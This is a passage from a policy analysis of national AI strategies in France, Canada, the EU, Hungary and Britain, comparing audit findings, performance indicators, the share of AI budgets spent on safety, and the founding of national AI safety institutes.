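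The French figures have a similar weakness. The number of AI start-ups in France doubled after 2021 to more than 1,000, but investors were putting large sums into AI in many countries at the time. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the companies would have started anyway.

The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had generally increased EU spending on AI research but had not significantly increased the accompanying private funding. In France, companies contributed far more to the IA Clusters overall than the required 20 percent. That is encouraging, though some of them might have paid for similar research without the programme.

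None of these results measures safety capacity. The number of new AI graduates, for example, does not show how many go on to test models for the state rather than build them for companies.

### Late computers and few business users

The second phase of France's AI strategy was meant to spread AI through the economy. Only one of its programmes, IA Booster, directly helped firms adopt AI, and its €10 million budget was about 1 percent of the phase's planned funding. Officials had cut it from €25 million because they expected a larger effect from investing in French AI companies whose products could spread quickly. The Cour des comptes concluded that the hoped-for acceleration had not happened. It also found that government offices were generally behind in using AI, and that schools, universities and adult education had been slow to adapt.

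An older French programme, Challenges IA, had companies and public bodies set problems for AI developers to solve. The sponsors adopted the resulting technology in only about a tenth of cases. A ministry evaluation attributed this to a lack of rigorous checks that the systems were robust enough for their intended use. Poor model evaluation held adoption back in this case, although strategies often treat safety and adoption as competing for money.

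Canada's longest delays were in computing. The strategy gave the Digital Research Alliance of Canada C$40 million to provide more computing power for AI researchers. The Alliance was three months late in asking suppliers for information, and later steps ran one to two years behind. Work due by June 2023 slipped to as late as March 2025. Many organisations had a say in the purchases, equipment was scarce, and the parties then had to agree on how to share the processors. Large language models increased demand so much that people involved came to see the project as a stopgap. A safety institute would find such delays even harder to manage, because the model it needed to test could be out of date before the chips arrived.

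The European Court of Auditors found similar trouble with the EU's shared infrastructure. EU-funded testing facilities, data-sharing schemes and an online AI platform had been slow to start. The testing facilities matter most for safety because developers can use them to try out AI systems for hospitals, farms, cities and factories, and to check whether the systems comply with the law. But they mainly serve developers who choose to use them, so they add less to oversight capacity than a laboratory working for a regulator would.

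Official counts of AI projects can also overstate progress. The EUROSAI report includes an Estonian audit from May 2025, which found that the responsible ministry listed 130 AI systems in the public sector. Experts doubted that many of these were AI, mainly because the systems could not learn from data. The auditors surveyed 58 organisations, and the 48 that replied had created about 30 AI systems between them. Most of these were still in testing and had not brought significant savings, better services or faster decisions. The two totals do not cover exactly the same organisations or years, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the official list.

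### France's four indicators

When the French government announced its second phase in November 2021, it included measures of success for 2025. Its priorities and budget then changed so much that in 2024 it adopted four new indicators, with targets for 2025 and 2030. The Cour des comptes sets them out alongside the priorities they were meant to track:

| Priority | Indicator | Target for 2025 | Target for 2030 |
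|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education and research | People gaining an AI degree or certificate through the strategy's programmes | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Higher education and research | World ranking of French AI research institutions, especially for publications | None given | First in the EU |
| Generative AI | Total fundraising by French AI start-ups | None given | First in the EU |
| Embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI | Same fundraising indicator as for generative AI | None given | First in the EU |
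| Adoption by businesses | Share of firms with more than 10 people using AI | 7% for specific systems, 15% for off-the-shelf ones | 20% and 40% |

None of the four indicators measures safety. A single priority covers trustworthy AI, AI that uses less energy, and embedded AI, which runs inside devices such as cars and robots. The government measured progress on all three only by how much money start-ups raised.

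That indicator could even worsen when safety testing works. If government testers found a dangerous fault in a leading French model and the company delayed its release to fix it, investors might hold back, reducing fundraising. A company could also raise €100 million for a system that nobody outside it had examined.

The lack of a safety indicator may not have affected many decisions. Officials used the four existing indicators mainly to publicise results, and annual updates were too infrequent to help much with day-to-day management. The national coordinator relied more on senior experts, partly because indicators could quickly go out of date. A safety target would not have guaranteed a larger budget, since adoption had precise targets and still received only 1 percent of the money. But auditors could at least compare the spending with the adoption targets.

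When the Cour des comptes followed up its earlier recommendations, it did not object to the lack of a safety indicator. In April 2023 it had asked the government to agree on objectives and priority indicators for AI policy. In 2025 it marked this recommendation as carried out because the four indicators existed. It had also called for a charter and examples of good practice to track the environmental impact of AI research and encourage responsible AI. It marked this as carried out because every programme now included an environmental assessment, though such an assessment does not show whether an AI system is safe.

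### Progress on trustworthy AI

The Cour des comptes described French progress on trustworthy AI as significant. It based this judgement mostly on things France had joined, won or created. France had succeeded in all five EU-funded competitions for AI testing facilities. Inria, the national computer science institute, had led work on a public ranking of language models for French. The government had also started a national AI safety institute by linking four existing bodies, though by June 2025 it had committed none of the €36 million programmed for this work.

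These are mainly inputs and outputs. They show that France had begun to build some safety capacity, but not that anyone had found a dangerous fault or persuaded a developer to fix one. The report's glossary defines trustworthy AI as AI that everyone concerned trusts throughout its life cycle. Like Canada's trust ranking, this definition is more about confidence than safety, although the glossary also lists lawfulness, ethics and technical robustness as principles.

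An earlier programme worked on making AI systems secure, reliable and fit for certification. Its largest project, Confiance.ai, released more than a hundred software components for industry and a white paper on trustworthy AI in critical systems. The programme also funded research on the safety of self-driving transport and helped French companies take part in writing international standards. It lost momentum when its coordinators left, and officials kept incomplete records of its funding and results, so it is hard to find out whether the components made any industrial system safer.

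The auditors put trust and security among the areas where France should build on its progress. They list five neglected challenges: training and jobs, business adoption, data, electronic components and related infrastructure, and the use of AI in government. Only one of their ten recommendations is directly about trustworthy AI. In it, they ask the government to carry out and continue its commitments on trust, energy use and sustainability, without specifying how to measure them.

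### What twelve governments measured

EUROSAI found a similar imbalance across its members. Of the 11 countries with a strategy or comparable initiative, nine had goals for skills, eight for adoption and seven for governance, trust and regulation. Countries measured skills by counting AI graduates or people in training, and adoption by the share of small firms using AI. The governance goals involved laws, oversight bodies and participation in international forums. A government can show that these are in place without showing how well they work.

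The auditors also asked how governments judged their own AI projects, which range from chatbots for citizens to software that looks for tax fraud. Only 44 percent could monitor and evaluate the results. Of the six countries that described their indicators, five measured productivity, workload or use of resources, three measured how much people used the systems, and only one had an indicator for security.

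Two of the six measured accuracy or another aspect of model performance. Performance is partly a safety matter, because a fraud detector with many false alarms can lead to investigations of innocent people. Counting only the indicators labelled "security" would therefore understate the attention governments paid to harm, but even the broader count covers a minority.

Fewer than half of the governments could evaluate their projects, yet 78 percent of those that answered reported productivity gains. Unless the two groups of governments were very different, some reported gains they had no regular way to check. EUROSAI recommends that governments measure service quality, model performance and risk as well as productivity, and agree on a minimum set of facts to report for every project.

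The auditors' questions limited what they could learn about safety. They asked useful questions about AI in government offices, such as whether governments required developers to check public AI systems for bias before use, how many projects had gone through a formal ethical risk assessment, and how many cybersecurity incidents had occurred. But none of the 92 questions covered whether the country had an AI safety institute, how many people it employed to test models, or whether those people could examine a company's model before release.

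All the countries reported having a body responsible for overseeing AI rules, but fewer than half reported a clearly defined AI budget. A country could have answered all 92 questions in detail without disclosing whether it had anyone able to test an advanced model.

### Safety work outside the scope

Canada's evaluators left out the standards pillar, the part of the strategy closest to safety, because the Standards Council of Canada, which runs it, is a Crown corporation (a state-owned company). One of the council's two programmes was on conformity assessment, or checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard, so the evaluation missed the work most likely to involve testing AI systems.

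The rest of the strategy also had a safety aim, since the three national institutes received money partly to encourage the responsible development and use of AI. None of the 11 evaluation questions asked whether they had done this. The questions covered the need for the strategy, investment, collaboration, skills, research and how the government distributed the money. One asked about economic and social benefits, which could include safer AI, but it did not direct the evaluators to look for it.

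The European Court of Auditors had a better reason to leave out the AI Act, because legislators had only just agreed on it and there was little to audit. But the Act contains most of the EU's binding AI safety requirements, so the auditors could judge progress on investment and infrastructure without determining whether Europe was getting better at controlling dangerous AI systems.

### Hungary's dated goals

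Hungary's 2020 AI strategy set dates for some safety-related goals, so it offers a small test of whether deadlines help. In *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore*, Ferenczy (2025), a student in Budapest, selected 22 of the strategy's 71 goals, favouring specific and measurable ones. The study drew on official documents, public financial records and expert interviews.

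The strategy's closest goal to oversight was a centre of expertise on AI regulation and ethics, due by 30 October 2020. Eötvös Loránd University set up such a centre, but Ferenczy found no website, publication or other product from it. The strategy also called for a system for rating health apps by June 2021, but there was no sign that one had opened.

Some goals that involved buying equipment or publishing data went better. A supercomputer with the planned capacity began operating by the end of 2022, about nine months late. The national data agency made 2,283 datasets available, against a target of 100. But the government let the web address for a campaign to teach 100,000 people about AI lapse, and a gambling company took over the address and kept the site's old design and logos.

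Ferenczy found public financial data for only half of the 22 goals, and three projects accounted for 98 percent of the documented money. The government was supposed to review the strategy every two years, but there was no trace of a review since 2020.

An online search can miss work that officials do in private. The ethics centre, for example, may have advised ministers without publishing anything, although outsiders could not then judge the advice. Ferenczy also favoured measurable goals, which probably made the strategy look easier to check than it was as a whole.

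A deadline can achieve little when the goal is only to create an organisation. In this case, an auditor who checked only whether the university had founded the centre could have marked the goal as met.

### What governments did next

The European Court of Auditors criticised the EU for leaving its €20 billion annual AI investment target unchanged since 2018. It also found that the Commission had not made clear how much each country should contribute and lacked a proper system for monitoring how its AI investments performed.

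According to the Cour des comptes, this criticism contributed to a change of direction in 2025. In February the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. In April it presented an action plan on computing, data, skills, adoption and simpler rules, and in October separate strategies for using AI in industry and in science. How much of this happens depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

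These measures responded mainly to the complaint that Europe was investing too little. The joint monitoring with the OECD, which the Commission reported in 2026, addressed the missing information more directly. Safety was a minor part of the action plan's main themes. Simplifying the rules could remove useless paperwork or weaken useful checks, depending on what legislators change.

France began the second phase of its national AI strategy without evaluating the first as a whole, and began the third in February 2025 without a thorough evaluation of either. The Cour des comptes called for such an evaluation in its first recommendation, along with a new secretariat under the prime minister by the end of 2025 to manage AI policy across government.

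As late as July 2026, Antoine Valentin, a member of the French parliament, asked the AI minister to report the results for each objective of the strategy's first two phases, in the written question *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He also complained that the post of national coordinator had been vacant for eight months, until March 2026. The minister had not replied a week later.

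One of the objectives Valentin mentioned was to capture 10 to 15 percent of the world market for embedded AI by 2025. The government's four 2024 indicators did not include that target. Replacing indicators partway through can make an earlier failure hard to see, which is a good reason to keep the original goals in view. Valentin also asked where the government would host a new chatbot for public employees and whether the hosting service had a security certificate, but he did not ask how many people could test AI models for dangerous abilities.

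Canada's 2026 strategy promised money for its AI safety institute. The earlier evaluation probably did not prompt this, because the evaluators did not ask about safety and left out standards. An evaluation can help a government improve its existing programmes, but evaluators can easily overlook a missing programme when they base their questions on the existing plan.

### Judging safety without a target

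Auditors can assess safety even when a government has set no target, because they don't have to rely on the government's own measures of success. The Cour des comptes compared the French strategy with recommendations that the mathematician Cédric Villani delivered to the government in March 2018. About a third of the recommendations were still largely undone in 2025. The auditors also didn't need a numerical target for ethics to point out that the government had announced an ethical framework for AI as one of four main themes in 2018, but then concentrated the first phase on research.

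Auditors can also criticise the targets themselves. The European Court of Auditors called the EU's investment targets vague, outdated and not ambitious enough for a region that wanted to compete globally. An auditor could similarly report that a government had promised trustworthy AI for years without deciding how to judge whether a system was trustworthy.

Governments have already accepted some standards that auditors could use. Of the ten countries that responded to EUROSAI, eight said their plans referred to all five of the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI, one of which covers robustness, security and safety. Auditors could ask each government what it has done to follow that principle, who is responsible and what evidence it has. They could then check how many testing posts are filled, which tests have been completed, what agreements exist on access to models and what developers changed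 after the tests.

Officials might object that it is unfair to judge them by a standard they never agreed to meet. The objection is reasonable if an auditor decides, say, that every country needs a hundred model testers, because ministers should decide that number, though auditors can establish how many testers a country has. It is much weaker if the auditor only asks how a government carried out a safety promise it made publicly.

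Auditors' lack of technical skill is a more serious problem. An auditor can confirm that an institute ran forty tests without knowing whether they would have revealed a dangerous ability. EUROSAI's leaders acknowledge that audit institutions need people and methods suited to AI, and every country that answered EUROSAI's question about industry reported a shortage of AI experts. Audit institutions could hire outside specialists or ask a second laboratory to repeat some of the tests. But repeating a test on an unreleased model would require the company's permission or a legal right of access, and some results might be too dangerous or secret to publish.

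Timing also limits what auditors can find. The French government announced its safety institute in January 2025, two months before the auditors began their main work. They could check its budget and organisation, but it was too early to expect much evidence of its effect. Auditors of other new institutes will face the same limit for a while.

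## Budget records: how much money went to safety

The French auditors examined the country's AI safety institute too early to judge its work, but they could see how much money it had. Dividing that sum by the strategy's total budget gives the safety share. It is hard to decide which budget lines count as safety, and to find a total that covers the same programme, years and kind of funding.

### France, line by line

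In November 2021 the French government announced €2.1 billion for the second phase of its strategy, of which the state would provide €1.5 billion. It later budgeted €1,055.2 million, according to the Cour des comptes. By the end of June 2025 it had committed €830 million and paid €289 million.

A narrow count of safety money includes only the €36.0 million for model evaluation and security, which is 3.4 percent of the programmed total. None of that €36.0 million has been committed or paid.

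Timing and slow procedures help explain those zeros. The government announced the safety line in January 2025, five months before the auditors' cut-off date, and had not yet chosen an agency to manage the money. Funding for the phase came from France 2030, a state investment programme in which any decision above €15 million needs approval from an executive committee and the prime minister. That approval alone takes several months. Other parts of the phase were slow too. The IA Clusters received their first commitment three years after they were announced, and a €40 million scheme for research chairs had also committed nothing.

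Some budget lines moved quickly, such as a scheme for energy-saving AI in local government that went from announcement to first commitment in about a month. The zero for model evaluation in June 2025 is weak evidence that the government was unwilling to pay, but a zero two years later would be much harder to excuse. It matters more that model evaluation was added more than three years after the phase launched, in what was meant to be its final year.

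A broad count takes in the whole budget heading for "embedded, frugal and trustworthy" AI, where frugal means energy-saving. Its seven measures, in millions of euros at 30 June 2025, were:

| Measure | What it pays for | Programmed | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded AI call for projects | AI components for use inside devices | 65.6 | 65.6 | 18.3 |
| European microelectronics project | Advanced chips | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
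| Model evaluation and security | Creating the safety institute | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge AI testing facility | Research equipment for decentralised computing | 24.9 | 24.9 | 8.7 |
| Energy-saving AI demonstrators | Environmental projects in local government | 18.7 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| DeepGreen | Open-source platform for embedded and trustworthy AI | 18.4 | 18.4 | 9.2 |
| Sectoral testing facilities | Testing of AI for health, farming, cities and factories | 7.4 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
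| Total | | 221.0 | 185.0 | 95.3 |

The heading's €221.0 million is 21 percent of the programmed money, six times the narrow share. But €140.5 million of it, nearly two-thirds, is for chips, embedded components and the equipment to develop them. A faster chip in a car does not help anyone find out whether the software running on it is safe, though it may be a good investment.

The two shares also move in opposite directions as money goes from programmed to committed to paid. The narrow share falls from 3.4 percent to zero. The broad share rises from 21 percent to 22 percent and then to 33 percent, mainly because the state had already paid the whole €50 million for the microelectronics project. By mid-2025, a third of the money paid out had gone to the heading that included trustworthy AI, but the safety institute had received none of it.

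The fairest count is probably between these extremes. The sectoral testing facilities belong in it because developers can use them to check their systems, and DeepGreen arguably does too. Adding both to the safety line gives €61.8 million, or 5.9 percent of the programmed total. Even this overstates safety funding, because some of DeepGreen's money is for embedded AI rather than trust.

Most of France's AI money went to research and higher education rather than business adoption. Research and higher education took €687.9 million, 65 percent of the total. The state programmed €10.0 million for business adoption and more than three times as much for model evaluation. The €10.0 million is a narrow count of adoption spending. A broader count could also include the scheme to speed up the use of generative AI, which was part of the €136.2 million for that technology, and support for companies that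 make AI products, since it ultimately aims at adoption too.

### Canada: two percent, twice

Canada had no budget line for model evaluation until 2024. The closest item in its AI strategy's second phase, which began in 2021, was C$8.6 million for standards. That is 1.9 percent of the phase's C$443.8 million, and it counts as safety spending only under a broad definition.

On 7 April 2024 the Canadian government announced C$2 billion for computing, C$350 million for adoption and C$50 million for safety (Rutka, *Federal government announces support for AI priorities*, CIFAR, 2024). Safety's share was 2.1 percent of the total. The C$50 million was for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened that November with "an initial budget of $50 million over five years" (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024).

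Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), which prepares the minister for questions in parliament, gives a more detailed breakdown. It lists C$200 million for start-ups and adoption through regional development agencies, C$100 million to help smaller businesses build and use AI, and C$50 million over four years for workers affected by AI. These add up to the C$350 million that Rutka described as adoption money. Excluding the support for workers, adoption and start-ups received six times as much as safety.

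Up to half of the computing money was also for industry. Up to C$700 million was for a competition to build private computing capacity, and up to C$300 million was to help Canadian businesses pay for computing. The remaining C$1 billion was for public infrastructure, including C$705 million for one supercomputing system.

The 2026 strategy repeated the 2024 pattern almost exactly. A government spokesperson put its new and expanded funding at C$2.3 billion, according to a Canadian Press report that the privacy group FIPA reprinted as *New $2.3B federal AI strategy looks to close adoption gap*. The safety institute's C$50 million is 2.2 percent of that. The sums in the strategy that appear to be new add up to C$2.36 billion, so the spokesperson's figure is plausible.

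That total excludes a C$500 million programme from the Business Development Bank of Canada, a state-owned lender, to help smaller firms finance AI tools. Including it would lower the safety share to about 1.7 percent. But excluding it gives a fairer comparison, because a loan that a firm repays is not the same kind of public spending as a grant or a salary.

The second C$50 million seems to be new money. The ministry's 2026 briefing lists the original C$50 million separately and describes the later sum as "an additional $50 million". The Canadian Press also called it additional. The two sums bring the institute's announced funding to C$100 million.

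How much the institute grows depends on when the government spends the second sum. If the government spends it before the first five years end, the annual budget could more than double for a while. If spending starts when the first sum runs out, the institute will last longer without growing.

Adoption and competitiveness dominated Canada's 2026 package far more than they did the French one. The government promised C$700 million in affordable computing for smaller firms, C$500 million for regional adoption and commercialisation, C$500 million for a fund to invest in growing AI companies, and C$130 million to turn research into businesses. Together, these four measures were to receive about 37 times as much as the safety institute.

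### Britain's larger share

In October 2026 the UK government promised an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That was twice the £60 million the same package added to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies.

The institute's share of the AI funding depends on which total is used. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the separate sums in the package to £621 million, which makes the share 19 percent. Four days later, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the AI funding in the Budget at more than £700 million, which makes the share no more than 17 percent.

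Either figure is several times the French or Canadian share, but the comparison favours Britain. The total covers only one package of new money. It leaves out the institute's existing budget and what the government was already spending on AI, including public computing for researchers. Safety's share of the UK's whole AI programme could be much lower than 19 percent.

A broad count of British safety spending would include everything under the Treasury's "AI Security" heading, which totals £415 million, or 67 percent of the £621 million package. Besides the £120 million, the heading contains £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems.

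Most of that money would fund the use of AI to defend against threats, some of which AI may make worse. The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures. A new treatment would protect people whether or not an attacker had used a chatbot to design the pathogen. It could therefore reduce the harm from a dangerous model, which counts as safety capacity under a broad definition, but it would not show which model was dangerous or lead its developer to fix it.

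Some of the cyber money is also industrial policy, since £25 million of it is for a challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity innovators. HM Treasury argues that the security measures as a whole will give investors confidence and help drive adoption. This makes it hard to separate safety spending from competitiveness spending in the package.

Security incidents seem to have helped the institute's case for funding. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that concern had grown after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in such incidents during testing. If the incidents did help, the large British share may reflect the events of one autumn more than a settled policy.

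### The shares side by side

| Package | Stage | Period | Narrow count | Broad count | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, phase two | Programmed | 2023–2025 | €36.0m of €1,055.2m: 3.4% | €221.0m: 21% | High |
| France, phase two | Committed | To 30 June 2025 | €0 of €830m: 0% | €185.0m: 22% | High |
| France, phase two | Paid | To 30 June 2025 | €0 of €289m: 0% | €95.3m: 33% | High |
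| Canada, phase two | Programmed | 2021–2031; standards money over five years | No sum for model evaluation | C$8.6m of C$443.8m: 1.9% | Medium |
| Canada, 2024 package | Programmed | Safety money over five years; others vary | C$50m of C$2.4bn: 2.1% | No further safety sums listed | Medium |
| Canada, 2026 strategy | Announced | Not stated | C$50m of C$2.3bn: 2.2% | Certification and standards have no stated sums | Medium |
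| UK, October 2026 package | Announced | Not stated for the institute | £120m of £621m: 19%; 17% or less of the larger total | £415m of £621m: 67%; 59% or less of the larger total | Low |

The French figures are the most reliable because auditors reported all three stages for each budget line. Canada's 2024 amounts are clear, but they cover different periods. The British percentages are the least reliable because the two totals differ and the package is only part of national AI spending.

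Strategies elsewhere often omit the figures needed to calculate safety's share of spending. The American, EU and Singaporean plans attached no separate sum to their safety goals, so that share would have to be worked out from the budgets of individual agencies. These governments may still have spent money on safety.

### Ways to get the wrong share

Annual and multi-year sums are easy to confuse. The first grant to Canada's safety institute is C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. Canada's 2025 budget proposed C$4.5 million a year for a Statistics Canada programme that measures AI and its effects. The institute therefore gets a little over twice as much per year, although its five-year total is eleven times the programme's annual sum. The statistics programme is ongoing, whereas the institute's grant has an end date.

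The British package also mixes annual sums with sums that have no stated period. It includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. That research would cost £30 million over three years or £50 million over five, so the total depends on how many years one counts.

Counting private contributions can distort budget shares in either direction. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Adding the full amount to the £621 million total lowers the safety institute's share from 19 to 15 percent, and also counting it as security money raises the broad share from 67 to 75 percent, even though the institute's funding and government spending stay the same. The credits may be very useful, but their face value may be well above what it costs the companies to provide them. France's original €2.1 billion had a similar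 problem, because about €600 million of it was to come from outside the state.

Governments also announce the same money more than once. Canada's 2025 budget proposed C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of that was already in the government's plans. The Dais' *Reflections on Canada’s 2025 federal budget* calculated that almost 90 percent of the budget's direct AI funding was not new. The C$800 million appears to be the money for the supercomputing system and a secure computing facility in the 2024 package, which together cost exactly that much according to the ministry's briefing.

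Adding the headline figures from 2024 and 2025 therefore counts those machines twice, which gives a total of C$3.3 billion and a safety share of 1.5 percent. Counting them once gives a total of about C$2.5 billion and a share of 2.0 percent. Re-announced computing money makes the safety share look smaller than it is, although a re-announced safety grant would make it look larger.

Sometimes the total is too broad. By the end of 2024, France had committed €3.4 billion to AI across all of France 2030, including AI projects in its other technology strategies. The €36 million is 1.1 percent of this sum, but that percentage compares programmed money with committed money, and a budget line first announced in January 2025 with commitments made by the end of 2024.

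If two similar countries employ the same number of testers, the one that counts military AI in its national total will show a lower safety share than the one that leaves it in the defence ministry's budget. Civilian and military spending can also be hard to separate within a single plan. Canada's 2026 strategy gives priority to applications with both civilian and military uses when it invests in particular sectors. The first phase of France's strategy included defence and security among its subjects, and its €1.3 billion came from such a mixture of sources that the Cour des comptes found the tracking patchy. Comparisons of safety shares between the two French phases are therefore unreliable.

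The most serious gap in the budget records is safety work paid for from general research budgets. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada points to safety research at Mila, the national AI institute in Montreal, and to tools for reducing bias at the Vector Institute in Toronto. Both are paid for from the money for the national institutes, not the C$50 million for safety. In France, the existing bodies behind the safety institute probably pay for much of the staff time from their own budgets, so €36 million is not the full cost of the work.

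If 5 percent of the €687.9 million for research and higher education went to AI safety without being labeled as such, that would add €34 million and almost double France's narrow share, from 3.4 to 6.7 percent. The 5 percent is only an assumption, and the true figure might be 1 percent or 10. But the uncertainty in this one budget line is about as large as the whole safety budget, so 3.4 percent is better read as "a few percent."

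### Does a small share mean neglect?

A government may spend a small share of its AI budget on safety because computers cost much more than testers, not because it cares little about safety. This common defence is a good one for Canada's 2024 package, which gave 2.1 percent of its money to safety. Without the C$2 billion for computing, that share rises to 12.5 percent.

Computing costs do not explain the small safety share in 2026. Most of that year's money was for other things, and excluding the C$700 million for computing raises the safety share only from 2.2 to 3.1 percent. In France, excluding the entire generative AI line, which included the extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer, raises the share only from 3.4 to 3.9 percent. In both cases, safety funding was small compared with grants, investment funds and university programmes, whose size ministers can choose.

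Cuts to other spending can also raise safety's share of a budget without improving safety. The French government cut the planned budget of its university AI centres by €90 million. The cut paid for no additional testers, but without it, safety's share of the programme would have been 3.1 percent instead of 3.4.

Regulation is a stronger reason to be cautious about budget figures. A law that requires companies to test their models before release puts most of the cost on the companies, so the state's budget includes only the cost of enforcement. A country with a strict law and a modest regulator could have a lower safety share than one with a well-funded laboratory and no law. The EU has put much of its effort into legislation, so a low figure there would mean less than the same figure in a country that relies on voluntary cooperation. Enforcement still needs money, though, and a low figure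 can also mean that a law has no inspectors.

Companies also pay for much of their own testing. By June 2026, 46 organisations had signed Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which commits them to measures that reduce risk. The public accounts do not include what they spend on these measures. It would be wasteful for a ministry to repeat every test that a careful developer has already run.

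A company decides what to test, how hard to look and what to publish, and it loses money when a bad result delays a product. A public tester is useful because it can check the company's tests. Checking takes far less money than building or testing a model from scratch, which suggests that a good safety budget can be small. But with almost no budget, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the 46 signatories are keeping their commitments.

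Percentages this small are a poor guide to whether an institute can do its job. If Canada had tripled the institute's money in 2024, to C$150 million, the safety share would still have been only 6 percent. But the institute would have had C$30 million a year instead of C$10 million, which might have been enough to run a serious testing programme instead of sampling a few risks.

### The budget beside the job

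Safety budgets are more informative when compared with the work that governments have assigned. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), the Canadian institute is to assess the risks of AI systems, study how they work and develop techniques for making them safer. It also evaluates models jointly with other countries' institutes, helps lead international research on AI-generated content, advises on policy and works with companies. CIFAR distributes the money for university projects, while the National Research Council, the government's research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses.

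The first grant pays for all of this and averages C$10 million a year. If one technical employee costs C$200,000 a year with overheads, that would support 50 people. But the grant must also cover research grants, international meetings and any computing that other bodies do not provide free, so it could support well under 50 full-time model testers. A single research partnership with the British institute, signed in July 2025, was worth C$1 million, a tenth of the average annual budget.

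When the institute opened, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila, said that advanced models made "substantial investment in AI safety research essential". The institute's budget of C$10 million a year would be substantial for a university group, but it looks small for a national institute with that list of duties. In May 2026 the government allocated C$66 million in computing subsidies to 44 business projects, an average of C$1.5 million each. The total was more than the institute's budget for its first five years.

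The National Research Council, which already runs projects for the safety institute, is to help lead the secure computing facility in the 2024 package. The council also has money to expand its own computing. If the institute's testers get regular time on these machines, they will have more equipment to use than the institute's budget suggests, but the spending plans don't reserve any time for them.

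France's €36 million is harder to judge because it has no stated spending period. Spread over five years, it would be €7.2 million a year for work involving four bodies: the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government unit that studies digital platforms. These bodies already have staff and equipment, so the money could fund more work than it would in a new organisation. But it might also be spent on their existing work and add few tests. The programme for energy-saving AI in local government, which involves about a dozen local authorities, has €18.7 million, just over half as much.

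Britain's £120 million is a much larger commitment. At £200,000 per person per year, it would pay for 600 person-years of work, such as 120 people for five years or 200 for three. The institute must also buy computing from its budget, and its duties include testing new systems, researching their risks and developing technical standards. The new money alone could still support a sizeable technical team. It would be hard to call this neglect, whatever share of British AI spending a fuller count showed it to be.

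The low cost of testing weakens one excuse for thin safety budgets. Doubling the Canadian institute's new money in 2026 would have taken another C$50 million, adding about 2 percent to the cost of the package. The government could have afforded this to examine what AI companies build, since it set aside C$500 million for its technology growth fund to invest in such companies.

A government may have other reasons to limit safety funding. An institute that can't recruit enough engineers gains little from a larger grant. Ministers may also prefer to see results before expanding a new body. Waiting is sensible for a year or two if somebody is measuring the results and the first grant is large enough to produce any.

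## AI safety institutes: what was built, by whom and with what results

Britain's AI Security Institute was the first AI safety institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with a similar organisation. Some of these bodies are working laboratories, while others are loose groupings of existing universities and agencies.

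| Institute | Start | Where it came from | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Taskforce in spring 2023, institute since November 2023 | Prime minister's decision, relaunched at the Bletchley summit | Part of the science ministry |
| United States | Announced November 2023 | Executive order and Bletchley summit | Centre within NIST |
| Japan | February 2024 | Government decision after Bletchley | Hosted by a public IT agency |
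| Singapore | May 2024 | New role for a research centre opened in 2022 | Centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | November 2024 | Spending package of April 2024 | Office in the industry ministry, with research partners |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Promise at the Seoul summit | Part of a state research institute |
| India | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a national programme | Hub in government linked to universities |
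| France | January 2025 | Seoul commitment, announced before the Paris summit | Federation of four existing bodies |
| China | February 2025 | Research institutions with official support | Association of existing laboratories and universities |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Seoul commitment, then the national AI plan | Unit in the industry department |

None of these bodies can order a company to hand over a model, and few of them publish a count of their technical staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Japan and South Korea each initially planned for a few dozen people. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). At $200,000 per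 person, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing, though experts from other agencies also take part in the centre's tests.

France's institute, INESIA, has no legal form of its own, so its member bodies have to hire testers and sign access agreements. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is also a network, with members such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but Chinese regulators hold the legal powers.

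Access to models varies as much as staffing does. The British and American bodies regularly test leading companies' models before release. Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with Japan's institute in October 2025, but most smaller institutes have worked mainly on testing methods and publicly available models.

### Summits, strategies and separate decisions

No national AI strategy planned the first two institutes. Britain's 2021 strategy had only asked the Office for AI to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up a testing team by a separate decision in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute that November, while hosting the first international summit on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park. According to the *Careers* page of the institute, now called the AI Security Institute,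 the government wanted technical expertise "available in the heart of government". Britain's 2025 action plan recommended supporting the institute, which was by then more than a year old.

The Biden administration announced the American institute at the same summit, two days after an executive order on AI safety. Earlier planning had some influence on the decision to house it in NIST. The 2019 American AI Initiative had given NIST the job of planning standards for trustworthy AI, which made it an obvious home for a body that would measure AI systems. The 2025 action plan gave the existing organisation new duties.

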